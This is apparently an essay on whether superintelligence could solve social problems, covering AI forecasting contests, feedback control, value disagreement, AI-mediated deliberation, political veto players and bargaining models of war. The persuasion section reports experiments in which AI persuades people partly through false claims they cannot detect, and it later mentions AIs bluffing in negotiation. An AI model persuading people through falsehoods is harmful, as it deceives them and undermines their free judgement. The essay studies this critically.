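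The best current evidence on how much of politics and economics is predictable comes from forecasting contests. One, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have outstanding records at such contests. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent every time earns 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in an earlier round the best AI model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081.

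By July 2026 the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had almost closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The benchmark now converts Brier scores to a scale on which 50 is a coin flip and 100 is perfect. Lightning Rod's own post, *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, reports that the superforecasters still led overall that month, with 69.3 against 67.7 for the company's model. On questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events, a Cassi AI system scored 76.6 in August and the superforecasters 75.6, according to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*.

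The human baseline in this comparison is weak. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the superforecasters answered different questions from the models, did so in mid-2024, and worked alone, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objections are fair.

Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid the first problem, because a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points a question. Their lead was 1.25 points in spring 2026, according to Metaculus, and 0.26 that summer, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Neither 2026 lead is statistically significant. Nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

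In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in an open forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth. One developer in Texas built the winner, and he says he spent less than 150 hours on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions covered events at most four months ahead.

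We can't tell from these scores whether forecasters are near a ceiling. Humans and machines would score about the same if both had reached the limit of what anyone can know, but also if machines were passing the human level on their way up. Dominus found that none of 527 entries to ForecastBench demonstrably beat the market price once he allowed for the number of tests, and that 442 did worse. That is consistent with a low ceiling, but about half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100, which left little room to do better.

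*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) also infers that AI forecasters are not close to their ceiling, because they still fail to read some web pages and sometimes misapply probability. De Neufville works with a company that makes such systems, though a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best humans.

Older evidence suggests that chaos did not limit ordinary forecasters. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 finding by Barbara Mellers and colleagues that superforecasters could pick out events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters 60 days ahead. In the formula for the prediction horizon, a horizon five times as long requires raising Δ/δ₀, the ratio of tolerable error to starting error, to the fifth power. If the regular forecasters' starting error was a third of the tolerable error, the superforecasters' would have to be 1/243 of it, which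 is 81 times smaller than the regular forecasters'. Superforecasters can hardly have known the present that much better, so most of their advantage probably came from better reasoning. Better reasoning might also help a superintelligence predict further ahead, but the finding doesn't show how much further.

Policymakers also need forecasts of what would happen under each of several choices. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast may mislead a policymaker because of confounding, as in the job-training example.

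### Control without prediction

The main objection to all these limits is that solving a problem often requires control, which may need very little prediction. Branwen quotes a paraphrase of the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Expert pinball players, as AI Impacts describes, catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is predictable, rather than trying to forecast twelve bounces.

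Feedback can keep the ball on course even when no instrument is precise enough to predict its path. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every bounce, placing it to within a millimetre each time. The error would grow to roughly five millimetres by the next bounce, and the nudge would bring it back to one. She could continue indefinitely, whereas a player with atomic precision but no nudges loses track after twelve bounces.

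The corrections have to come before the error grows too large. If infections double every three days and health officials learn of them 15 days late, an outbreak is 32 times bigger by the time they see it. With a delay of three days, it has only doubled. A superintelligence that gave officials faster tests would help them control the epidemic even if nobody could forecast its course.

Buffers such as insurance and grain reserves work without a forecast. Suppose each farm's income varies by 40 per cent in a typical year, independently of the others. The average income across 10,000 farms then varies by 0.4 per cent, so an insurance scheme can protect every farmer without predicting whose harvest will fail. A drought that hits all the farms at once would bankrupt the scheme, but a grain reserve could still feed people.

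Most problems that recur or develop gradually, including recessions, epidemics, crop failures and much of poverty, can be managed by responding to them as they appear, without long-range prediction. The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge could barely predict evictions, but a fund that pays the rent when a family first misses it doesn't have to predict them. A central bank adjusts interest rates every few weeks without knowing what the economy will look like in five years. Unpredictability is therefore a weak reason to expect a superintelligence to fail at these problems.

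Control is less of an option where it would mean steering people's private decisions. A city can retime its traffic lights every minute, but an aligned AI could not correct each citizen's choices every day to keep a society on course. *Chaos in Humans* also casts doubt on whether anyone could fully control a human brain, because that would take precise signals inside it more than once a second.

The objection fails for single, irreversible choices, because nobody can correct them. In October 1962, President Kennedy had to decide whether to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Better surveillance would have helped him. Brenner recounts that American spy planes had not flown over the island for 38 days, and that analysts wrongly concluded it held no offensive missiles because the Soviets had never done such a thing. But no surveillance could have established how Nikita Khrushchev would respond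 to an air strike, and he may not have known himself. A wrong guess could have started a nuclear war, with losses that no buffer would have covered.

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which gave both sides time to react and left him free to do something else later. Leaders can often replace one irreversible step with several smaller ones, and a superintelligence might be very good at finding such steps. But leaders can't do this when they have only minutes to decide whether to launch missiles on a warning that may be false. A superintelligence could estimate the odds that the warning was real better than any general, but it couldn't try again if it were wrong.

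## Disagreement about values

Even with an exact estimate of the odds, Kennedy would have had to decide how large a risk of nuclear war was worth taking to get rid of the missiles. Two advisers who accepted the same odds could still have given him opposite advice. The same difficulty affects many problems that are less dramatic.

### Facts, interests and values in assisted dying

People may disagree about a policy because they believe different facts, because they stand to gain or lose different things, or because they hold different values. Most disputes involve all three. One example is the dispute over assisted dying, in which a doctor helps a patient die at the patient's request.

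Some of the dispute over assisted dying is factual. Opponents fear that relatives will press old people to ask for death, or that doctors will wrongly tell patients they have less than six months to live. Oregon has allowed assisted dying since 1997 and the Netherlands since 2002, so researchers have decades of records to study. Family pressure leaves few traces in those records, but a superintelligence could probably estimate how often it happens much better than anyone has so far.

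People also disagree because their interests conflict. An insurer may save money if some patients die sooner, while a nursing home may lose money. A disabled man who depends on a tight public budget may worry that officials will find his death cheaper than his care. Better information can worsen this kind of conflict, because each party can see exactly what it would lose. Bargaining between parties with fixed interests is also difficult for reasons that don't depend on anyone's moral views.

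The rest of the disagreement is about values. Suppose everyone accepts that a law would let 1,000 people a year avoid a painful death, and that ten others would be pressured into dying when they wanted to live. One voter thinks the law is clearly worth having. Another thinks a state must never accept those ten deaths, however many people benefit. A third would oppose the law even if nobody were pressured, because she believes doctors must not kill.

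How much a disagreement stems from values, and how much from expected consequences, varies from person to person. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that two people may disagree about euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. A pollster could identify these people by asking opponents whether they would accept legal euthanasia if its safeguards worked perfectly. A hospice doctor who has seen relatives bully patients might say yes, but a bishop who believes that life belongs to God would say no.

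People at both ends of this debate probably base their views mainly on values. Facts matter most to people in the middle, who accept the practice in principle but fear abuse, and who may well decide a close vote. Financial interests probably play a small part, because few voters would gain or lose money. Such interests play a larger part in the immigration debate, where some workers fear lower wages and landlords expect higher rents.

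The factual part of the disagreement is the only part that intelligence can clearly resolve, because good evidence gives both sides a reason to move towards the same answer. Even on factual questions, some people choose their facts to suit their values. If a superintelligence proved that the safeguards worked, some opponents who had complained about them would find another objection.

### Wicked problems

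Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, called problems "wicked" when people cannot agree how to state them. Their first criterion is that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. The description a city chooses largely determines the remedy. For example, a planner who sees homelessness as a shortage of cheap flats will build flats, while one who sees it as untreated addiction will open clinics.

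Unlike an equation, a wicked problem also has no stopping rule and no final test of whether it has been solved. A city council, for example, may disagree about whether moving people from the street into crowded hostels counts as progress. Rittel and Webber held that a society with many outlooks has no "undisputable public good" and no objective definition of equity. They concluded that a social policy can't be correct or false, and that social problems have no definitive solutions.

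That conclusion is too strong. Smallpox was a social problem by most definitions, but nearly everyone agreed on what would count as solving it, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. The political scientist B. Guy Peters complained in 2017 that scholars had stretched the term "wicked problem" to cover almost any difficult problem.

The ten criteria also combine difficulties with different causes. Every attempt at a solution counts, because planners can't undo its effects, and every wicked problem is essentially unique, which leaves planners with few comparable cases. A superintelligence could reduce both difficulties by finding smaller, reversible steps and by testing programmes in many villages at once. It would have much more trouble with the lack of an agreed test of success. A donor therefore learns little about whether AI could solve a problem from hearing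 it called wicked. It is more useful to ask whether the parties could agree in advance on what result would count as success.

### Arrow's theorem

People who can't agree on a result may still agree on a procedure, such as a vote. But voting can fail to produce a clear answer, even when every voter has consistent preferences. Suppose three legislators must choose between a ban on assisted dying, a narrow law for people who are dying, and a broad law for anyone whose suffering is unbearable.

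| Legislator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ban | Narrow law | Broad law |
| Ben | Narrow law | Broad law | Ban |
| Chloe | Broad law | Ban | Narrow law |

Chloe prefers the ban to the narrow law, as does Ana. Chloe's reason is that she thinks a law only for the dying discriminates against everyone else who suffers. Ana and Ben prefer the narrow law to the broad one, and Ben and Chloe prefer the broad law to the ban. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

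If the legislators vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, whoever sets the order decides the result. Starting with the two laws leads to a ban, because the narrow law beats the broad one and then loses to the ban. Starting with the ban and the narrow law leads to the broad law, and starting with the ban and the broad law leads to the narrow one.

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a better rule could always avoid such trouble. He considered rules that take each voter's ranking of the options and return a single ranking for the group, with no cycles. In the usual modern version of his theorem, the rule should meet four conditions:

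1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. **Pareto.** If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
3. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two against each other.
4. **No dictator.** No voter's preferences always become the group's preferences, whatever the others want.

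Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule meets all four conditions when a finite group of two or more voters ranks three or more options. Majority voting between pairs of options fails because it can produce a cycle.

Awarding points avoids cycles but violates independence. Suppose each voter gives two points to a first choice, one to a second and none to a third. Three voters rank the options A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points against 6 for A. If the two voters now move C to the bottom, ranking the options B, A, C, then A wins by 8 points to 7, even though no voter has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

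A superintelligence would face the same mathematical limit. It could count votes faster, predict how people would vote and examine millions of voting rules. But any rule it found for combining individual rankings into a group ranking would break at least one of the conditions.

One way around this problem is to ask how strongly people favor each option, not just how they rank them. Suppose the legislators score each option from 0 to 10. Ana gives the ban 10, the narrow law 9 and the broad law 0. Ben gives the narrow law 10, the broad law 4 and the ban 0. Chloe gives the broad law 10, the ban 2 and the narrow law 0. The narrow law wins with 19 points, against 14 for the broad law and 12 for the ban.

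The total makes sense only if a point means the same for everyone. If Chloe cares three times as much as the others, her scores should be 30, 6 and 0, and the broad law wins with 34 points. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring the strength of preferences does not avoid Arrow's result unless welfare can also be compared between people. The paper *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* calls the assumption that such comparisons are possible "questionable" and adds that people could gain influence by exaggerating how much they care.

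A superintelligence might detect exaggeration and learn a great deal about Ana's and Chloe's feelings from their behaviour or brains. But someone would still have to decide which measurements show equal welfare and whether Ana's distress at other people's choices should count at all, and these are partly questions of value.

Arrow's theorem is less damaging to democracy than it may sound, because it doesn't imply that every vote produces a cycle. There would have been no cycle among the three legislators if Chloe, like the other two, had ranked the options by how close they were to her favourite on a line from strict to permissive. Many groups are also content to use rules that violate independence. The theorem does mean that a group has to choose which condition to give up. A more intelligent adviser could explain the consequences of each choice, but that wouldn't show that any of them was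 correct.

### AI as a mediator

An aligned AI could still narrow many disputes. It could give the hospice doctor good evidence about safeguards and look for a law that Ben and Chloe both prefer to their current second choices, perhaps one with broad eligibility and a long waiting period. It could also help people reflect, for instance by asking a voter why she thinks a patient may refuse a ventilator but may not ask for a lethal drug.

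The best-known experiment on AI mediation used the Habermas Machine, a system that Google DeepMind researchers built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants, usually in groups of five, each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many group statements, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winners. Members ranked the winning statements and criticised their favourite, and the system wrote new versions in response.

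To compare the machine with people, the researchers trained one member in each of 75 groups to write group statements and offered a bonus for good ones. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, so professionals might have done better.

The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues found that the gap between the percentage of a group that agreed with a position and the percentage that disagreed grew by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person who turns a 3–2 split into 4–1 widens the gap by 40 points, so the average effect was equivalent to roughly one such switch in every five groups. Another 372 people read one another's opinions without a mediator, and their groups didn't converge. But groups seemed to converge just as much when a human mediator had written the winning statement, which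 suggests that the procedure mattered more than whether the mediator was a human or an AI.

The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit didn't move. This may be because mediation works less well on values than on facts, or because people had already heard every argument about Brexit. The experiment didn't separate the two explanations.

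People may also endorse a statement without agreeing on a policy, because the statement may be a fair description of their disagreement. Tessler and colleagues accept this as a legitimate outcome. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that with thousands of participants, a system that seeks the most endorsement might produce bland statements with little content. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a deeper objection from the critic Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas himself never made consensus its goal.

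Minorities have particular reason to worry about a machine that looks for broad approval. In the 2024 experiments, minorities made up 29 per cent of the divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues that minorities need a guarantee that holds in every deliberation, not only on average. It suggests voting rules that let a group block a share of the possible statements in proportion to its size. These rules protect minorities better, but people who favour majority rule could reasonably object to them.

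Later experiments give some reason to think that AI helps groups more when a question has a right answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to pick the correct candidate from a list, and 56.5 per cent succeeded with an AI facilitator, compared with 32.6 per cent without one.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 participants in groups of three to divide money among charities, a task with no right answer. Each discussion lasted five minutes. There was $7,200 of real donations at stake, and groups that agreed more had more influence over where the money went. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one. They said it made the discussion more inclusive, although neither the transcripts nor the surveys showed more equal participation. The facilitators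 also shifted the share of money going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points.

These two experiments are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could achieve with months of patient conversation, because they differed in much more than the kind of question and five minutes is a short time to reconsider one's values. The shift in donations is more worrying, because people trusted the process more in the same conditions where the AI influenced the result.

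Months of conversation would also take up a lot of each participant's time. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because present systems still require participants to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Representatives could negotiate day and night. But if Ana's representative accepts a narrow law after a million rounds of argument that Ana never heard, she may feel no more bound by the result than before.

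### When persuasion counts as agreement

An AI could also end a dispute by persuading one side to give up its view. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people to test how well current systems persuade. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best, and the researchers paid them to prepare for about eight hours.

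The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something non-political, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Extra coaching did not significantly improve the debaters' results. The AI had no advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased their donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

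The AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it made more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

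These results don't show that AI can overturn deep moral convictions, because the participants were paid volunteers, the issues were ordinary policy questions, and many of the changes may have been in factual beliefs. But a superintelligence would presumably be far more persuasive. If it talked the bishop into supporting assisted dying, it is unclear whether that would solve anything.

Whether his change of mind counts as agreement depends on how it came about. One test is whether he would still endorse it after learning exactly how the AI had persuaded him. He probably would if it had shown him a contradiction in his own beliefs, but probably not if it had overwhelmed him with dozens of claims, some of them false. Another test is whether the AI could have talked him into the opposite view just as easily. If so, his new opinion shows how persuasive the AI is and isn't evidence about the merits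 of the law.

A critic could reply that ordinary politics often fails these tests too. Campaign advertisements mislead people, and many voters could not explain where their opinions came from. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly suggest that AI persuasion could leave people better informed if it displaced something less accurate. But they warn that the companies that build the most persuasive systems could gain power by deciding which positions those systems will argue for. Misleading advertisements at least face competition, which an unmatched AI persuader may not.

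An aligned AI should give people reasons they can check and are free to reject. If rival campaigns each had a powerful AI, many voters would hear excellent arguments for both sides and might end up about as divided as before.

### Would everyone agree after enough thought?

Perhaps people would come to agree about values through honest reflection if they had much more time and better help. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover moral truths as it discovers truths in physics, and people who reasoned well might come to accept them. Bostrom has suggested that philosophy makes slow progress because the human brain is badly suited to it. If so, a better mind could settle questions that people have debated for millennia.

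Anti-realists deny that there are such truths. On one common version of their view, what is right for a person depends on what she would want after ideal reflection, and two people who start with different values could end with different ones without either making a mistake. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 per cent towards anti-realism. They were also split among the main theories of what makes an act right. Since they have thought about ethics more than most people, their disagreement is some evidence that reflection doesn't easily lead to agreement, but a few decades of human thought may be far too little to reach it.

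In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, a way to build an AI without first settling such questions. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act where those improved wishes agreed and mostly hold back where they conflicted. For example, nearly everyone's improved wishes would probably include an end to malaria, so the AI would work to end it. If improved versions of Ana and Chloe still disagreed about assisted dying, the AI would leave that to them.

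The proposal depends on how much people's wishes would converge and on the method used to improve them. The bishop might say that his best self prays more, while Chloe might say that hers drops every belief she can't defend. Forethought argues that anti-realists have no neutral way to choose between such methods, so different people may reach different conclusions when they reflect. Yudkowsky's condition that people would have "grown up further together" might reduce the differences, but a critic could object that it partly assumes the agreement it is supposed to find.

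MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that present agreement is a good guide to future agreement. Two people who start together and walk ten metres in any direction are still close, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. Nearly everyone now wants health and wealth, largely because these help with almost any goal. Once people have plenty of both, they will turn to the goals themselves, which differ. Someone who cares only about pleasure might want to live in permanent bliss with no other desires, while someone who cares about achievement would regard that as a disaster.

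One could reply that moral views have already converged a good deal, since slavery has few defenders now and even dictators claim to be democrats. Forethought answers that power, trade and technology may have contributed more to this convergence than reflection did. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. This example shows that pressure can change sincere beliefs, but it is weak evidence that pressure explains the end of slavery, since some people also made great personal sacrifices to argue against it.

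Even if moral truths exist and a superintelligence finds them, people may not act on them. Forethought suspects that the correct view would strike most people as strange. Many people already believe they should give more to charity and still don't. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and people might likewise ask their AI how to promote the values they have, without asking whether those values are right.

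These arguments are strongest against a very demanding kind of convergence. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would agree closely enough to bring about a future nearly as good as possible, and they think small differences could lose most of its value. Curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty require much less agreement. They imagine two rival moral views that both rank those two goals at the top and differ only much further down. Disagreement about values is therefore a poor reason to expect malaria to persist after superintelligence, but a much better reason to expect continued disputes over assisted dying or over what people may do with entire galaxies.

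AI may also create new disputes. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human with people who would welcome AI successors with quite different values. Both groups want to avoid an obvious catastrophe, but beyond that they may want opposite things.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in compromise than in convergence. Suppose Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. If Bob agrees to recycle and Annie agrees to stop dropping litter, both will think the world has improved, without either changing their values. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this moral trade. Superintelligence could make it much easier by finding deals nobody had noticed and enforcing contracts between people who don't trust each other. People with ordinary tastes might even take the Milky Way and leave the other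 galaxies to people who want to create as much happiness as possible.

But the same bargaining power makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract money from someone who does. Forethought warns that if people carried out even a few such threats, the harm could offset much of what people had gained from trade.

Trade also works best when people care about different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that two people who both value worship, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. The two communities that want the same sacred hill are in a similar position. A superintelligence could search for another site, a payment or a promise that one of them would accept in exchange for the hill. If both believe that giving it up would be wrong at any price, no such trade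 exists.

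## Opposing interests and institutions that block known solutions

People can agree on a goal, know how to reach it, and still fail. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (January 2026), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama recalls an engineer at a leading AI company suggesting that advanced AI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that engineers already know what a good city water system looks like. But residents don't want to pay higher bills for one, unionised workers at the water authority don't want to lose their jobs to automation, and business owners don't want the streets torn up. The finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes. In many poor countries, armed "water mafias" also buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. Fukuyama writes that a superintelligent machine might understand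 these obstacles but would have "no way of overcoming" them.

That conclusion is too strong. Fukuyama writes that such a city lacks an "implementation plan", and planning is cognitive work. A superintelligence could design a tariff that keeps the first few buckets a day cheap, find ways to lay pipes without closing streets, and work out which employees the new system could retrain. Some cities have carried out such reforms with human planners. The water utility of Phnom Penh, in Cambodia, cut its losses to leaks and theft from about 70 per cent of its water in 1993 to about 6 per cent by 2010. But its director, Ek Sonn Chan, says that an army general held a gun to his head in a dispute over a water meter. Ek prevailed because the prime minister backed him, and a better plan would not have supplied that backing.

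### The cuts to HIV treatment

The withdrawal of American money for HIV treatment has put far more lives at risk. For two decades, a US programme called PEPFAR has paid for much of the antiretroviral treatment that keeps Africans with HIV alive. In January 2025 the US government froze almost all foreign aid. Stover, Sonneveldt and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance on HIV, tuberculosis, family planning*, estimated that a permanent end to US funding would cause 4.1 million additional AIDS deaths in 55 countries from 2025 to 2030. Estimates from their six models of the epidemic ranged from 1.6 to 6.6 million.

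The estimate assumes that all US funding ends, that nobody replaces it, and that treatment and prevention shrink in proportion to PEPFAR's share of each country's HIV spending. In Zambia, for example, the share of people with HIV who receive treatment would drop from 94 to 44 per cent. Stover and colleagues found that restoring only the treatment funding would prevent most of the extra deaths.

Events in 2025 were much less extreme. The Straits Times' *World HIV fight under pressure despite progress* reports that US contributions fell by 26 per cent and that governments acted quickly to protect treatment. AIDS deaths fell from 600,000 in 2024 to 570,000 in 2025. The forecast of 4.1 million extra deaths implies an average of about 680,000 a year, which would have more than doubled the toll.

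The cuts probably still killed many people. *The impact of the PEPFAR funding freeze on HIV deaths and infections* (Hontelez, Goymann and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a 90-day freeze would cause 60,000 to 74,000 extra deaths in seven African countries by 2030, or 21,000 to 28,000 if waivers let treatment resume after four to eight weeks. *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* cites model estimates of more than 120,000 deaths from the disruption by November 2025. Total deaths could fall despite this toll if they would have fallen faster without the cuts. But these figures come from models, and the official estimates don't yet capture the full effects of the cuts. UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026) warns that the epidemic is likely to resurge.

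Meanwhile, HIV prevention drugs were improving. Lenacapavir, an injection given twice a year, prevents infection. UNAIDS (2026) reports that 175,000 people in nine African countries had received it by October 2026, and that generic versions will cost about $40 a year from 2027. Yet allAfrica's *Decades of Gains Against Aids Could Unravel As HIV Funding Dries Up* reports that about 446,000 fewer people got preventive drugs of any kind in 2025 than in 2024. Outside donors supply up to 98 per cent of the money for HIV in Nigeria and 94 per cent in Mozambique, so clinics there can close when a foreign legislature votes to cut aid.

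Better technology could reduce that dependence. If a superintelligence found a cure that cost five dollars and took one visit, Nigeria could pay for it without asking anyone. Amodei similarly argues that a one-time malaria vaccine would be much easier to distribute than repeated treatment. Cheap solutions reduce how much other people have to give up, though they still require those people's consent.

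### Why the losers block a reform

In the water and HIV cases, the missing input is someone's agreement, or enough power to go ahead without it. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* makes the same point about American health care and defence procurement. It argues that AI might have creative ideas for reforming them, but that people have had such ideas for decades and lacked the political will to act on them. Political scientists have a more precise way to describe this obstacle than "a lack of political will".

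George Tsebelis calls a person or body a veto player if existing policy can't change without its agreement. In the United States, for example, an ordinary law needs the House of Representatives, the Senate and usually the president. Each extra veto player can only shrink the set of reforms that everyone will accept. If a water project needs six approvals and each has an independent 80 per cent chance, the project has only a 26 per cent chance of going ahead. Approvals are rarely independent in practice because veto players bargain, but bargaining helps only if they trust that the deal will be kept.

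Suppose the new water system is worth $100 million to residents and would cost the utility's workers $10 million in lost wages. If the city paid the workers $15 million over ten years, everyone would be better off. The workers can block the project now because a strike would stop the pumps. Once the pumps are automatic, the workers lose that leverage, and the next mayor could cancel the payments. If the workers see only a one in four chance that the city will pay, the promise is worth $3.75 million to them, which is less than the wages they would lose, so they will strike. The city would have to promise more than $40 million to win them over, and a future mayor would be more tempted to cancel the larger payments.

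A superintelligence could help a good deal here, for example by proposing that the city borrow the money and deposit it with a foreign bank, which would release it to the workers on the day the automatic pumps start. This works if both sides trust the bank and the courts behind it. The same arrangement would fail with the armed resellers, because no court would enforce a bargain with them and paying them would invite other gangs to demand the same.

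Voters may also block a reform because they can't tell whether they will lose from it, as the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in 1991. Imagine 100 voters, of whom 40 know that a reform will make them $1,000 richer. Of the other 60, 20 will also gain $1,000 and 40 will lose $1,000, but nobody knows which. Each of the 60 expects to lose about $333 on average, so the reform fails by 60 votes to 40, even though 60 people would have gained from it. An AI that could tell voters how the reform would affect them would remove this obstacle and reverse the result, although the 40 losers might then fight harder.

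Some solutions need hardly any collective agreement. Amodei observes that mobile phones spread quickly across sub-Saharan Africa through ordinary markets, and that people usually adopt new technology when each can choose for themselves. The technologies that society has held back, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. A superintelligence would therefore do more for a city by inventing a cheap household water purifier than by drawing up an excellent plan for the water mains, although the purifier would not help families who have no water.

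### When both sides have AI

The people who want to block a reform can use AI too. Economists often model a contest by assuming that side A, which puts in effort *a*, beats side B, which puts in effort *b*, with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). If reformers and resellers lobby the city council equally hard, each wins half the time. If AI makes both ten times as effective, the reformers' chance is 10/(10 + 10), which is still one half, and the odds stay the same for any other factor that multiplies both efforts equally.

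Unequal gains matter. If AI makes the reformers ten times as effective and the resellers five times, the reformers' chance of winning rises to 10/15, or two in three. In some contests, the same gap would matter more. If the odds depended on the cubes of the two efforts, for example, the reformers' chance would be about 89 per cent.

The contest also wastes resources, and better AI doesn't necessarily reduce the waste. In the simple model, two equal sides competing for a contract worth $100 million would each spend $25 million, because spending another dollar would raise a side's expected winnings by less than a dollar. If AI let both sides buy ten times as much lobbying per dollar, the council would receive ten times as many arguments, but the two sides would still spend a total of $50 million, half the contract's value.

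Amodei reaches a similar conclusion about politics as a whole. He expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty by its nature, but sees "no strong reason" to think it will favour peace or democracy in the same way, since it can help both sides of a conflict. He worries that AI may even favour autocrats, because it is likely to improve propaganda and surveillance.

To shift the advantage to democracies, Amodei proposes that a coalition of them secure the supply of advanced chips, deny them to its adversaries and build military superiority, while offering to share the benefits of AI with countries that join. He also hopes that uncensored AI could give every dissident an adviser as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped to bring down Slobodan Milošević's government in Serbia. These proposals might work, but they depend on who gets the better AI and how they use it, and greater intelligence doesn't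 determine either. Arena Magazine asks how China would react to the coalition plan and whether attempting it might start a war.

### Fearon's bargaining model of war

War wastes far more than lobbying does. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states that understand this still fight. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1. State A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting. On average, war is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Any treaty that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the territory, and B the rest, is better for both than fighting. Because war always destroys something, a range of such treaties always exists. Fearon offered three reasons why rational leaders may not agree on one.

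One obstacle to a settlement is private information. Suppose A believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, because it has a secret weapon, while B puts A's chance at 40 per cent. A will then demand at least 0.7 of what is in dispute, and B will concede at most 0.5. A could reveal the weapon, but B might then find a defence against it. If A only claimed to have one, B would have reason to doubt it, because a weak state would claim the same.

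AI could probably remove much of this problem. Better analysis of satellite images would give both sides more accurate and more similar estimates. They might also jointly build an AI mediator that runs on a sealed computer, inspects both arsenals, and reveals only a proposed treaty. Each side would have to trust that the machine wasn't leaking secrets and that the other side had shown it everything. It would be harder to determine how much suffering a leader is willing to accept, and each state's AI would also be very good at bluffing.

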